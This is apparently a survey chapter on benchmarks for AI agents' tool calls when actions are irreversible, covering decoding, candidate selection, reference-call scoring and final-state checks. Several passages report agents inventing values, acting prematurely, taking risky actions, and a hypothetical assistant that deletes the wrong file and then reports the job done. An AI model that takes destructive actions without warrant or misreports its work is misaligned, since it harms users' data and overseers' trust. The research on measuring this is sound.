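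Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic tests systematically underestimate the risk of dangerous outputs, because many such outputs appear only when a tester samples repeatedly and varies the prompt. If an assistant writes a destructive call in 1% of samples, a greedy test may never show it. A tester who samples needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

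Joshi and colleagues go further and argue against deterministic inference as a general goal. The example with 100 tasks doesn't support that. A company whose model scored 100% with greedy decoding and 90% with sampling could turn sampling off, and its users would be better off. Publishing the greedy score while leaving sampling on would be a mistake.

### Equal accuracy, unequal losses

All the measures so far give every mistake the same weight. Suppose two models each fail on 10 tasks out of 100. The first fails by not acting, so the user has to do the job by hand, and each failure counts as 1 unit of harm. The second fails by deleting the wrong record, and each failure counts as 100 units. Both models have an accuracy of 90%, but the first does 10 units of harm in total and the second does 1,000.

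The difference between permanent and temporary mistakes is the reason to worry about irreversible actions. If permanent mistakes are worse, a benchmark has to record which kind the model made. Limiting the model to one try and scoring that greedy action doesn't do this, and neither does pass^k.

The same costs change which assistant looks best in the wildcard example. Let deleting both budgets cost 100, and let an error message or a refusal cost 1. The average loss per request is then:

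| What the assistant does | Right file deleted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Executes the greedy call | 0% | 100 |
| Executes one sample | 55% | 35.1 |
| Votes over 100 candidates | about 98% | about 1.6 |
| Refuses to act | 0% | 1 |

The vote scores far higher than refusing on accuracy, but refusing loses less. With these losses, acting beats refusing only if the chance of the bad deletion is below 1%. The numbers are invented, and the vote would win comfortably if the loss for the deleted budgets were 20. Asking the user first could beat both if the loss from a short question is less than 1. But a benchmark that scores the first action against a reference deletion would mark the question as a failure.

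*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) designs automatic checks around this difference in consequences. The paper separates clean failures, where the agent gets an error and can try again, from silent failures, where an action changes the wrong thing and nothing signals it. The checks run before each action and block it if they can't confirm it. Wrongly blocking an action usually means only that the agent has to try again.

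Edits to program files show how much the form of an action matters. An agent can specify an edit by line number ("replace lines 40 to 52") or by quoting the text to replace. When Althoubi shifted files by one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of them. Edits that had to match the quoted text exactly never changed the wrong place. If the text didn't match, the edit failed and left the file unchanged.

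Shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) are harder to check. On a test set of 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the full check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. When it skipped one ambiguous type of option, it flagged 7.0% of the valid commands and missed no additional invalid ones. A simpler version, which checked only the syntax and whether the program existed, caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones.

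These checks test whether an action is well formed and can run, but not whether the user wants it. Deleting `budget_2026.xlsx` is a valid call on an existing file, so it would pass even if the user wanted to keep the file. To catch that mistake, a person or another model has to compare the call with the request.

### What greedy decoding has going for it

Greedy decoding is still a reasonable default for a benchmark, mainly because it is repeatable. It involves no random draws, so another team that runs the same model on the same tasks should get nearly the same answers, and a change in the score is more likely to reflect a change in the model.

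On some tasks, greedy decoding does as well as sampling on average. *EVALOOOP* (2025) tests how long models can keep a repeated programming task going before they fail. Across 13 models, greedy decoding averaged 6.38 rounds and sampling 6.37. *EVALOOOP* uses greedy decoding because it performed equally well and was easier to reproduce. Equal averages can still hide differences on single tasks, as the mathematics question with the 89% error rate shows.

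Repeated tries also multiply the number of runs. Xu and colleagues compared 27 models on 795 requests with one try each, for a total of 21,465 runs. Estimating pass^k from eight tries would have taken 171,720. Some of those requests went to live services, so repeating them would also have meant more calls to other people's servers.

Some systems use greedy decoding. If a company sets the temperature to zero and executes the first call its model writes, the 2023 rule matches its product exactly, and the argument from irreversibility holds. The rule fits other systems less well. *EVALOOOP* gives 0.7 as ChatGPT's default temperature, so a greedy score for the same model would have measured slightly different behavior from what ChatGPT's users saw.

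A benchmark can keep greedy decoding for all these reasons without the claim that irreversibility requires it. That claim would also exclude systems that evaluate several possible actions but execute only one.

### Choosing among candidates before execution

Many recent agents check proposed actions before executing one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of models that predict what an action will do, orders these checks by how strongly they intervene. A gate accepts or rejects a single proposed action. A ranker picks the best of several. A corrector triggers new proposals if none is good enough. In each case, the environment receives at most one action per step.

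The name Best@3 can be misleading because *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses it for two different comparison methods. In the step-level version, the agent writes three candidates at each decision and executes one. In the trajectory-level version, it completes three whole runs and submits the best. Only the step-level version would work in a folder with one copy of each file.

Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, studied what an agent can do when it can't save its environment and return to it later. Such an agent can't undo a step or copy the environment to see where different actions lead. This rules out search methods that explore the same position many times, which work well in board games. The paper's example is a Docker container, an isolated software environment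 where programs can make changes that are hard to save reliably. A tester can start a fresh container, but repeating the earlier actions is slow and may not lead to the same state.

The remaining option is one-step lookahead. The agent samples several actions, a separately trained model called a critic estimates how likely each is to lead to success, and the agent executes the one with the highest estimate. On 50 real software bugs, this raised a fine-tuned Qwen model's success rate from 22.8% to 32.4% when the agent could start over, up to ten more times, whenever a run ended without a submitted answer. Without restarts, the rate rose from 16.2% to 26.8%. The gain is about ten points either way, but the figures without restarts are the relevant ones for irreversible actions.

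Bhandari and colleagues left out the specially trained critic and asked a stronger, ready-made model to choose. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, used a separate set of terminal tasks, TerminalBench-Lite, and varied the judge while keeping the same 9-billion-parameter model, TMAX-9B, as the source of candidates. The table gives success rates in per cent:

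| Study | Source of candidates | Judge | Candidates | Without choosing | With choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | K2-Horizon | stronger models | 4 | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | K2-Horizon | stronger models | 8 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | stronger models | 4 | 47.5 | 52.8 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | stronger models | 8 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
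| Kang and colleagues | TMAX-9B | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| Kang and colleagues | TMAX-9B | itself, from a list | 8 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Kang and colleagues | TMAX-9B | itself, in pairs | 8 | 50.0 | 54.8 |
| Kang and colleagues | TMAX-9B | itself, with extra training | 8 | 50.0 | 57.1 |

The choice of judge matters far more than the number of candidate actions. Having GPT-5.6 Sol choose among actions written by TMAX-9B raised the score by 18 points, so the small model was often producing a better action than the one it would have executed. The gain was only one point when TMAX-9B did the choosing. Scoring only the model's first action would miss these gains.

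The baseline in these studies is one sampled action, not a greedy one, so the gains don't show how much choosing would add to greedy decoding. Some of the smaller differences may also be luck. K2-Horizon's gain with four candidates is about 1.6 standard errors if all attempts count as independent. (That is a rough figure, since both settings used the same tasks.)

Choosing among candidates also takes many tokens. Bhandari and colleagues report that their agents wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as usual. When Kang and colleagues compared eight candidates in pairs, each step took 28 comparisons, and the judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per run, compared with 600 when it chose from a list.

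Li and colleagues trained a scoring model on pairs of alternative tool calls. Across six comparisons, their agent's success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was on average 9.93 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method in each. Choosing between calls before executing them explains only part of this gain, because they also used the scores to train the agent.

Their reason for choosing early is more relevant to irreversible actions. When they took failed runs back one step and let the agent continue, 95% still couldn't be recovered, and going back four steps left 76% unrecoverable. Even in an environment that allowed it, undoing the last action would have saved very few of these runs.

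None of these success rates measures permanent damage, and an agent can complete more tasks while taking more risks. Bhandari and colleagues used a language model to check for risky actions in runs on 36 hard tasks. With candidate selection, the share of runs with risky actions fell from 10% to 3% for Qwen3.6-35B but rose from 3% to 4% for K2-Horizon. Neither change was statistically significant.

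Their judge may even have encouraged hasty actions. They told it to pick the action most likely to make progress, and it favoured editing, installing and testing over reading files. It also favoured chaining several commands together, and runs became 40 to 50% shorter. For the office assistant, a similar judge might choose `delete_file` over `list_files`, or a chain of both that deletes a file before the model has read the list.

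*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a system for choosing among a programming agent's next actions, instructs its judge to favour actions that destroy nothing and lose no data. The judge can follow this instruction reliably only if it correctly predicts what a command will do. Kang and colleagues found that 67% of the clear mistakes made by their specially trained judge came from misunderstanding a command or misjudging whether it could run in the current environment. They advise developers to keep human approval for irreversible actions, even when a model has already compared the candidates.

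## Tests that compare single calls with a reference

Benchmarks that test single calls include a reference call, so a scorer can compare the model's call with it and catch a wrong deletion, such as that of `budget_2026.xlsx`, before anything runs. These tests are harmless and need few resources, so they are a good first check on a model that will handle irreversible actions. They can't protect users after deployment, because real requests don't come with a reference call, so a judge inside a deployed agent has to predict whether a command is right.

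The hard part is deciding which differences from the reference matter.

### Parsing the call before comparing it

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, trained a model to write calls that load machine-learning models from public libraries. They decided against marking the answers with unit tests, which run code and check what it does, because too many answers can be right. More than 40 models can classify an image, and one family, DenseNet, comes in four configurations. A call that works therefore isn't necessarily equivalent to the reference.

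They compared abstract syntax trees instead. A syntax tree is the structure a programming language's software builds when it reads code. For `delete_file(path="budget_2025.xlsx")`, the function name is at the root, the argument `path` is below it, and the file name is below that. The tree leaves out spaces, line breaks and the style of quotation mark, so these can't lower the model's score.

The scorer also checks only the arguments that the benchmark's makers selected. In one of the paper's examples, a call loads the model DenseNet-121. The scorer checks the function, the source and the model's name, but ignores `pretrained=True` because that argument is optional.

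Ignoring optional arguments makes sense when scoring calls that load a model, but it could hide a serious mistake with other tools. Suppose the office assistant's `delete_file` had an optional argument, `purge_backups=True`. A scorer that ignored it would accept a call that turns a recoverable deletion into a permanent one.

Patil and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, which are calls that match nothing in their collection of functions, from errors, which use the wrong existing function or use the right one incorrectly. Without documentation, GPT-4 hallucinated 78.65% of the time and made errors 3.13% of the time on calls for the TensorFlow Hub library. For Torch Hub, another library, the rates were 36.55% and 24.7%. These results are from early 2023, but the distinction is still useful because a call to a nonexistent `erase_file` only returns an error message, while a call to `delete_file`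 with the wrong year deletes a budget that should have been kept.

The same research group used syntax trees for its leaderboard. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the method easily scales to thousands of functions. That is plausible, since nobody has to build a working version of each function.

BFCL's category names are easy to misread. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), which uses the leaderboard as its main test, explains that "multiple" refers to the number of functions available. A "multiple" task still needs only one call, while "parallel" tasks need several. In other tasks, none of the available functions is suitable, and the model should call nothing. For example, an assistant whose only function is `delete_file` should not call it when a user asks about the weather.

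### Comparing what the call does

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) executes the model's calls. A call counts as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returns the same result. Engineers spent 98 person-days building 73 working tools, and computer science students then wrote dialogues and recorded the correct calls. The team discarded about a fifth of the 400 dialogues for faults, leaving 314 with 753 calls.

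The next table applies each method to four possible answers from the office assistant. The reference call is `delete_file(path="budget_2025.xlsx")`, the function returns only "deleted", and the tester restores the folder before each call. The benchmark includes only one spelling of the path.

| Model's call | Same text? | Same syntax tree? | Same output? | Same effect and output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
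| `delete_file(path='budget_2025.xlsx')` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `delete_file(path="./budget_2025.xlsx")` | no | no | yes | yes |
| `delete_file(path="budget_2026.xlsx")` | no | no | yes | no |
| `list_files()` | no | no | no | no |

Only the last method accepts every correct deletion and rejects the wrong one. The syntax-tree comparison's error is less dangerous here, because it rejects a correct deletion that is written differently, while the output check accepts a call that deletes the wrong budget.

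To compare effects, a tester must be able to run the tools and restore the data. API-Bank resets its databases to their default values at the start of each evaluation, which Xu and colleagues could not do with the live cat-picture service.

External searches needed a different solution because their results change over time. API-Bank recorded the results of the searches in its dialogues once and wrote them into the tools. This keeps the right answer constant, but a model that words its search differently may get nothing back, even if the real search engine would have found the same page.

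All four methods reject `list_files()`, although checking the file names is the most careful thing the assistant could do first. To accept this call, the tester would have to allow more than one sequence of calls that reaches the goal. A wider definition of "the same call" wouldn't help, because listing files and deleting one are different actions.

### BFCL's executed calls and their status in 2026

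BFCL has also scored single calls by executing them. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the documentation for a version in a public collection of tests, gives an example in which a loaded die lands on six 60% of the time and the user wants the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which returns about 0.0013.

A model could also count the rolls that are not sixes and write `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)`. Fifteen non-sixes is the same event as five sixes, so the function returns the same number, apart from rounding. A syntax-tree comparison with the reference would reject this call, but an output check could accept it.

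Some of the executed tests use outside services whose answers, unlike probabilities, change from one day to the next. NVIDIA's *Agentic Benchmarks*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, notes that some of these tests need access keys for services such as Yahoo Finance and Urban Dictionary. A correct call can therefore fail because a share price has changed or, in Xu and colleagues' OpenWeather task, because a weather reading has been updated. *ParaTool* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools, lists other problems with tests on live services, including outages, usage limits and changes in reply format.

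The leaderboard's software seems to have moved away from executing single calls. The package page for the March 2026 release, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describes separate results for "live" single-turn, "non-live" single-turn and multi-turn tasks. It lists no category in which single calls are executed, though its introduction still calls the leaderboard "executable".

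The documentation of EvalScope, a testing library that includes BFCL, changed in a similar way. The older page, *bfcl v3*, describes running the model's calls directly. The newer page, *BFCL-v3*, lists two syntax-tree groups, a relevance group and a multi-turn group.

The package page gives no reason. The problems other testers describe suggest that access keys and answers that change may be the reasons.

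Syntax-tree comparison is still in use. *Notation Matters*, a study of compact formats for tool descriptions, reported results from it in May 2026, and *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* did so in August 2026. BFCL still executes calls in its multi-turn tasks, but to check the state of a simulated environment.

Other organisations have kept the executed category. NVIDIA's software offers it, while the Inspect Evals version, updated in February 2026, supports only the simplest executed tasks. Two BFCL scores from the same year may therefore come from quite different tests.

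The word "live" is also confusing. *Notation Matters* leaves out the live tasks because, it says, they call public services whose responses change. But *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes them as user-contributed samples, and the package page mentions contributions from companies and open-source projects. "Live" therefore appears to describe where the tasks came from. EvalScope lists them under syntax trees, and that scorer never calls the services, so changes in their responses can't affect it.

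### Supplying the correct history

Single-call marking can also cover tasks with several steps. The tester gives the model the correct earlier calls and their results, asks for the next call, and marks only that. If $g$ is the user's goal, $D$ the function descriptions and $M$ the model, as before, and stars denote the reference calls and their results, the model's answer at step $t$ is

$$\hat{a}_t = M(g, D, a_1^*, o_1^*, \ldots, a_{t-1}^*, o_{t-1}^*)$$

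The scorer compares $\hat{a}_t$ with $a_t^*$. In an ordinary run, the history would contain the model's own calls and whatever came back from them.

In *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) used this method, which they call static evaluation, on the ToolBench from the ToolLLM paper. That benchmark relies on thousands of online services, and some broke down or ran out of quota during testing. A model tested during these failures would have scored lower because of them. Static evaluation uses recorded results in the history, so every model is tested on the same situation at every step.

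Suppose the office assistant's reference run calls `list_files()` and then deletes `budget_2025.xlsx`, but the model first calls `delete_file(path="budget_2026.xlsx")`. The tester marks the first step wrong and discards the call. At the second step, the model receives a history in which it listed the files and both budgets still exist. If it then deletes `budget_2025.xlsx`, it scores one out of two.

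The method keeps one error from spoiling the later steps, so the tester can see that the model handles the second step well. But it also keeps the model from seeing the consequences of its own mistake, so the tester can't tell from the score whether the model would have noticed the missing file, told the user, or carried on and deleted the other budget.

In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) used fixed histories to build tests for the judges that choose among an agent's possible next steps. Each of the 984 cases has a history, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. In their "offline sampling", a model proposes an action after a correct history. If the proposal differs meaningfully from the reference, it becomes a candidate for the wrong action. The environment never executes the proposal, and the next step continues from the reference run.

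They also used online sampling, in which an agent runs freely from beginning to end. A language model then reads the failed runs, finds the first wrong step in each and suggests a correction. Unlike offline sampling, online sampling captures errors that build on each other, but it makes it harder to see which step caused the failure.

The reference run isn't always the only valid one, so some of the "wrong" actions from offline sampling might have been fine. To filter these out, ToolPRMBench used three language models to judge whether the reference action was strictly better than the alternative. It kept the cases where all three answers were yes, dropped those where all three were no, and used human reviewers to check some of the rest. Human judgments matched the models' in 96 of 100 randomly sampled cases.

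Most fixed-history scores have no such filter, so they mark valid alternatives as wrong.

### ToolTalk and the rate of incorrect actions

*ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) scores mistakes differently depending on whether they could change anything. The benchmark simulates a personal assistant with 28 tools for email, calendars, alarms and similar jobs. Some are "action tools", which can affect the outside world, for example by sending a message or deleting an event. The others only look things up. This sense of "action" is narrower than the usual one, which covers anything a model emits at one step.

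An unnecessary inbox search does little harm and may turn up something useful. Deleting the wrong alarm, in Farn and Shin's example, could make the user oversleep. They add that an assistant might notice and reverse such a mistake, but that not all actions are reversible.

ToolTalk has 78 conversations with 178 turns in total. The 28 easy conversations, one for each tool, have a single tool call each. The other 50 are hard and have at least three calls each. GPT-4 suggested scenarios for the hard conversations, and Farn and Shin wrote the conversations.

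For each user message, the model receives the correct conversation up to that point. It can then make any number of calls, seeing the result of each, before it replies to the user. Before the next message, the tester replaces the model's calls in the history with the correct ones. Within a turn, the model continues from its own calls, so it can list the files, read the names and then delete one.

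The scorer accepts a lookup if its results are identical to those of the reference lookup. For action tools, it compares the arguments using rules written for each tool. For example, email recipients can be in any order, and the scorer checks an optional argument only if the reference gives it a value. Free text, such as a message body, needs a similarity score above 0.9. A message that gives the wrong meeting time but is otherwise the same may pass such a threshold.

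A call is an incorrect action if it uses an action tool, matches no reference call and runs without an error. Emails and messages are an exception, since they count even if the recipient's address is invalid. If $A$ is the set of action calls the model made and $I$ the set of incorrect ones, then

$$\text{incorrect action rate} = \frac{|I|}{|A|}$$

A conversation succeeds only if the model makes every reference call and no incorrect actions.

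Suppose the office assistant deletes `budget_2026.xlsx`, lists the files, notices its mistake and deletes `budget_2025.xlsx`. It has made the one reference call, so its recall is 100%. But one of its two deletions was wrong, so its incorrect action rate is 50% and the conversation fails. The listing doesn't count against it. If the first deletion had instead failed with an error because the assistant misspelled the file name, the conversation would have succeeded.

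Farn and Shin tested two OpenAI models from June 2023, so the results are history:

| Model | Conversations | Success | Recall | Incorrect action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | easy | 85.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | easy | 92.8% | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | hard | 26.0% | 69.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4 | hard | 50.0% | 79.0% | 25.1% |

GPT-4 completed almost twice as many of the hard conversations as GPT-3.5, but about a quarter of each model's actions were wrong. Choosing GPT-4 for its higher success rate would not have made each deletion any safer.

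Some mistakes came from acting too early. A user would say "I want to create an event", and the model would invent a plausible time instead of asking for one. Premature calls made up 32.0% of GPT-4's 50 failed turns and 26.9% of GPT-3.5's 67. An invented value is mostly harmless in a lookup, but in an action it can put a false entry in someone's calendar.

The incorrect action rate is informative only alongside the success rate, because a model can have a low rate without being careful. A model that can't use the delete function, for example, won't delete the wrong file, but it won't be a useful assistant either. When Farn and Shin removed the descriptions of the tools and their arguments, GPT-4's incorrect action rate on the hard conversations fell from 25.1% to 13.0%, and its success rate fell from 50% to 34%. They suggest that the tools became harder to use, so fewer calls ran at all.

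It also gives every incorrect action the same weight. ToolTalk's tools include one that adds a reminder and one that deletes the user's account, and a mistaken call to either increases $I$ by one, even though the user can remove an unwanted reminder in a few seconds. For irreversible actions, it would be more useful to compute the same rate only over calls that the user can't undo.

### From single calls to whole tasks

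A high score on single calls can go with a much lower one on whole tasks. If each call is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nothing can be repaired, ten calls all succeed with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 59.9%. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Accuracy per call | All of 10 calls right | All of 50 calls right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
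| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

An agent that gets 99% of single calls right fails about four in ten tasks that take 50 calls, while one that gets 99.9% right fails about one in twenty. On a leaderboard of single calls, the difference between the two looks negligible.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that misunderstands one part of a task is likely to get related parts wrong too. If a model makes 50 wrong calls across 100 tasks of ten calls each, its accuracy per call is 95%. The share of tasks without an error could then be anywhere from 50%, if every wrong call falls in a different task, to 95%, if all 50 fall in the same five tasks. The figure of 59.9% within that range holds only if errors are independent.

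A tester with fixed-history results doesn't have to guess where in the range a model falls. It is enough to count the tasks in which the model got every step right. Under greedy decoding, and in an environment that always responds in the same way, these are also the tasks that it would complete by the reference route in a real run. If its first call matches the reference, its history at the second step is the reference history, and so on to the end. (This requires identical calls. A call that the scorer accepts despite a small difference, or reasoning that the model keeps in its history, could change what it writes next.)

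The count leaves out runs that succeed by another route or recover from a mistake. Both are common enough to change which model looks better. Shen and colleagues ran the same two OpenAI models on fixed histories and on whole tasks with live services:

| Model | Next action matches the reference | Whole live tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.67% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4 | 55.52% | 57.2% |

ChatGPT scored slightly higher on single steps, but GPT-4 passed far more whole tasks. The first column covers tasks with tools that also appear in the benchmark's training data. On tasks with tools not in that data, the two models were almost level, at 54.67% and 55.26%.

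Recovery from errors may explain part of the reversal, and so may the reference runs. Shen and colleagues attribute these runs to ChatGPT in one place and to GPT-4 in another. If ChatGPT produced them, it had an advantage in the first column because it was compared with its own runs. ChatGPT also judged which live tasks passed. The results show that the two kinds of score can disagree, but not how much they would disagree if the reference and judge were neutral.

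The same study tested a search strategy that lets an agent compare different paths and switch between them. With it, ChatGPT's pass rate rose from 40.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-4's from 57.2% to 71.1%. Much of the difference between whole-task and single-step scores may therefore depend on the agent being able to try another path, which doesn't help after an irreversible deletion.

In 2025, Patil, Mao and colleagues found that the best models excelled at BFCL's single-turn calls but still struggled with memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long chains of reasoning.

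For irreversible actions, the behavior after a mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes. Suppose two assistants delete `budget_2026.xlsx` by accident. One stops and tells the user, who may still have a printout. The other goes on to delete `budget_2025.xlsx`, as the user originally asked, and reports that the job is done. A fixed-history test would give both assistants the same score for the wrong deletion, and the second could earn an extra point for deleting `budget_2025.xlsx`.

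## Tests that compare the final state of a simulated environment

In a final-state check, a wrong deletion runs, and each mistake affects what the model can do next. A fixed-history test discards the deletion and continues as if it had never happened.

### From a starting database to a mark

The check has four steps:

1. The tester loads a fresh copy of the starting database, $s_0$.
2. The model acts until it finishes. Each action changes the state from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t)$, and the last state is $s_T$.
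3. The tester loads another fresh copy and runs the reference calls on it, which gives the goal state $g$.
4. The scorer compares $s_T$ with $g$ and passes the run if they match.

*UniACE* (2026), a framework for running several agent benchmarks in one format, builds goal states by replaying recorded actions. It uses these actions only to produce the goal state, so the model doesn't have to take the same ones.

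Suppose the office assistant can also read and create files, and the user again asks it to delete last year's budget. Two runs might go like this:

| | Clean run | Run with a repaired mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | `list_files()` | `read_file("budget_2026.xlsx")` |
| Call 2 | `delete_file("budget_2025.xlsx")` | `delete_file("budget_2026.xlsx")` |
| Call 3 | none | `create_file("budget_2026.xlsx", ...)` |
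| Call 4 | none | `delete_file("budget_2025.xlsx")` |
| Folder at the end | `budget_2026.xlsx` | `budget_2026.xlsx` |
| Mark | pass | pass |

If the assistant copies the contents correctly, both runs end with the same file, and a pure final-state check gives them the same mark. ToolTalk's scorer would have marked the second run as a failure, because the wrong deletion executed without an error.

In a real office, the recreated file might lack its comments, its version history and the links that colleagues had saved. A simulator that stores only file names and contents does not represent these losses.

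The second run passes only because the assistant read the file before deleting it and could therefore restore its contents. If a mistake permanently destroys something in the simulator that the goal includes, the model cannot pass, whatever it does afterwards. A final-state check therefore penalizes permanent mistakes more than repairable ones, as it should. Its weakness is that a simulator may let a model repair damage that would be permanent in real use.

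### Exact goals and assertions in τ-bench

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't read. In one task from Yao and colleagues, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do either the return or the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. In the correct run, the agent changes the database only by returning the water bottle, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

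The reward is a product of two marks, each 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

One score is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal, and the other is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. The agent can look up anything in any order. But one extra change anywhere in the database fails the run, even if it affects a customer unrelated to the request.

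An exact comparison is fair only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instructions don't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose different cards in different runs. Yao and colleagues revised the instructions until they found no more ambiguities. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with zero or low success rates.

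τ-bench's scorer compares databases, so Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025) are wrong to object in *ToolSandbox* that it makes agents match one predetermined sequence of actions. Their other objection, that τ-bench leaves no room for correcting errors, is close to the truth, because its databases keep traces of many mistakes. If an agent cancels the wrong reservation, the record stays in the database with the status "cancelled". In the shop, the agent can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so it can't correct a return of the wrong item. The agent can't undo these actions within the simulator itself, and the score reflects that.

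*$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company and a different kind of check, the assertion, which is a condition that must hold at the end of a task. It also gave the simulated customer functions of its own, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off on a simulated phone. A task might start with airplane mode on and no service. The agent has to guide the customer to the right setting, and the scorer then checks that the phone's service status is "connected". Barres and colleagues combined 15 groups of small problems into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 of them.

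The telephone tasks use only assertions. Assertions allow several good outcomes, but also unwanted changes that none of them check. An agent could switch on roaming for a customer who never needed it and still pass, because the phone would be connected. An exact comparison would fail that run.

### Counting unwanted changes in WorkBench and AppWorld

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compares the complete contents of five simulated office databases with the one correct outcome for each task. Its 690 tasks cover calendars, emails, customer records, projects and website statistics. A model can recover from an error and still pass. In one example, a model tries to add a task to the "Front End" board, learns that the board is called "Front end", and tries again. The run passes because the failed attempt changed nothing in the databases.

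Besides accuracy, Styles and colleagues report side effects, meaning runs that changed the databases in a way that doesn't exactly match the correct outcome. A run that fails without changing anything has no side effects. Subtracting both figures from 100 gives the share of harmless failures. These are GPT-4's results from 2024, which are history now:

| Area | Correct | Failed with side effects | Failed without changing anything |
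|---|---|---|---|
| Website statistics | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| Calendar | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Email | 48% | 6% | 46% |
| Project management | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Customer records | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| Several areas at once | 40% | 29% | 31% |

GPT-4 was least accurate on customer-record tasks, but most of its failures there left the data intact. It was most accurate on calendar tasks, which had more than three times as many side effects. If calendar errors were serious, it would have been a mistake to choose where to deploy the model by accuracy alone.

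The side-effect rate doesn't measure how serious the changes were. In the website statistics area, the only function that creates anything draws a plot, so many of the side effects there were probably unwanted plots. An unfinished job also counts as a side effect. If the user asks the model to cancel two meetings and it cancels only one, the databases don't match the correct outcome, even though its one change was right.

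AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, uses assertions and also tests for unintended changes. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that evolve, describes the environment as nine everyday apps with 457 functions and about 100 fictitious users. The agents write programs that call these functions, so they can pay a simulated roommate without spending real money. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training teams of small models, people wrote the assertions for the 750 tasks by hand.

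A check of this kind can be expressed with two conditions. Let $\Delta(s_0, s_T)$ be the set of records that differ between the start and the end, and let $W$ be the set of records that the task permits the model to change. A run passes if

$$\text{all assertions hold in } s_T \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(s_0, s_T) \subseteq W$$

If a task asks the model to pay a roommate, the assertions might require a payment of the right amount, and $W$ would contain that payment and the two balances. The wording of the payment note can vary, which an exact comparison wouldn't allow, but a second payment to someone else would fail the run. Deleting a record and recreating it exactly doesn't fail the run, because the record isn't in $\Delta$.

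### Events during the run in ToolSandbox and BFCL

ToolSandbox can fail the run with the repaired mistake because it also checks what happens during the run. Its 1,032 scenarios have milestones, which are events that must occur, and some have minefields, which are events that must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's mobile service is off. The model has to turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order, before sending the message, which must then appear in the database.

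Each milestone gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the scorer takes the best average that respects the required order. The final score is

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times I(\text{score}_{M-} = 0)$$

where $M+$ stands for the milestones, $M-$ for the minefields, and $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A model that matches three milestones perfectly and a fourth at 0.6 gets an average of 0.9. If it also triggers a minefield, it gets zero.

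Lu and colleagues mainly use minefields for tasks that are impossible with the functions provided. In one of these, GPT-4 invented the current time and used it in a calculation, which set its score to zero. A tester could add a minefield for any call that deletes `budget_2026.xlsx`, and the assistant would then fail even if it recreated the file. However, the tester has to anticipate each mistake, and a minefield for that file would not catch the deletion of a third file.

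BFCL's multi-turn tasks check the state after every user turn. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents through conversations, counts 800 tasks in four groups of 200, with a base group and one group each for missing arguments, missing functions and very long contexts. *RC-GRPO* (2026), another paper on training, lists a file system, a social network and a support-ticket system among the simulated services.

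In each turn, the services' public fields must match those that the reference calls produce, and the results the model obtains must include those of the reference calls. If the user asks for the number of lines in a file, the model can't pass by guessing without reading the file. Extra calls aren't penalized as long as the state matches at the end of the turn.

The user's messages in BFCL come from a fixed script. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that the scripted user never answers a proposal, so a model that asks before deleting something fails the turn. Asking first would protect a real user who has no backup.

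*LEAP* (2026), a paper on having a smaller model propose an agent's next calls, executes BFCL calls in a copy of the simulated services and passes only the chosen branch's state to the next turn. The official scorer then marks the final state and the responses, so a bad deletion in a discarded branch doesn't affect the mark.

The designs differ mainly in which unwanted changes can lower the mark:

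| Benchmark | What the scorer requires | An unwanted change elsewhere | Delete and perfectly recreate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop and airline | identical database and required information | fails | passes |
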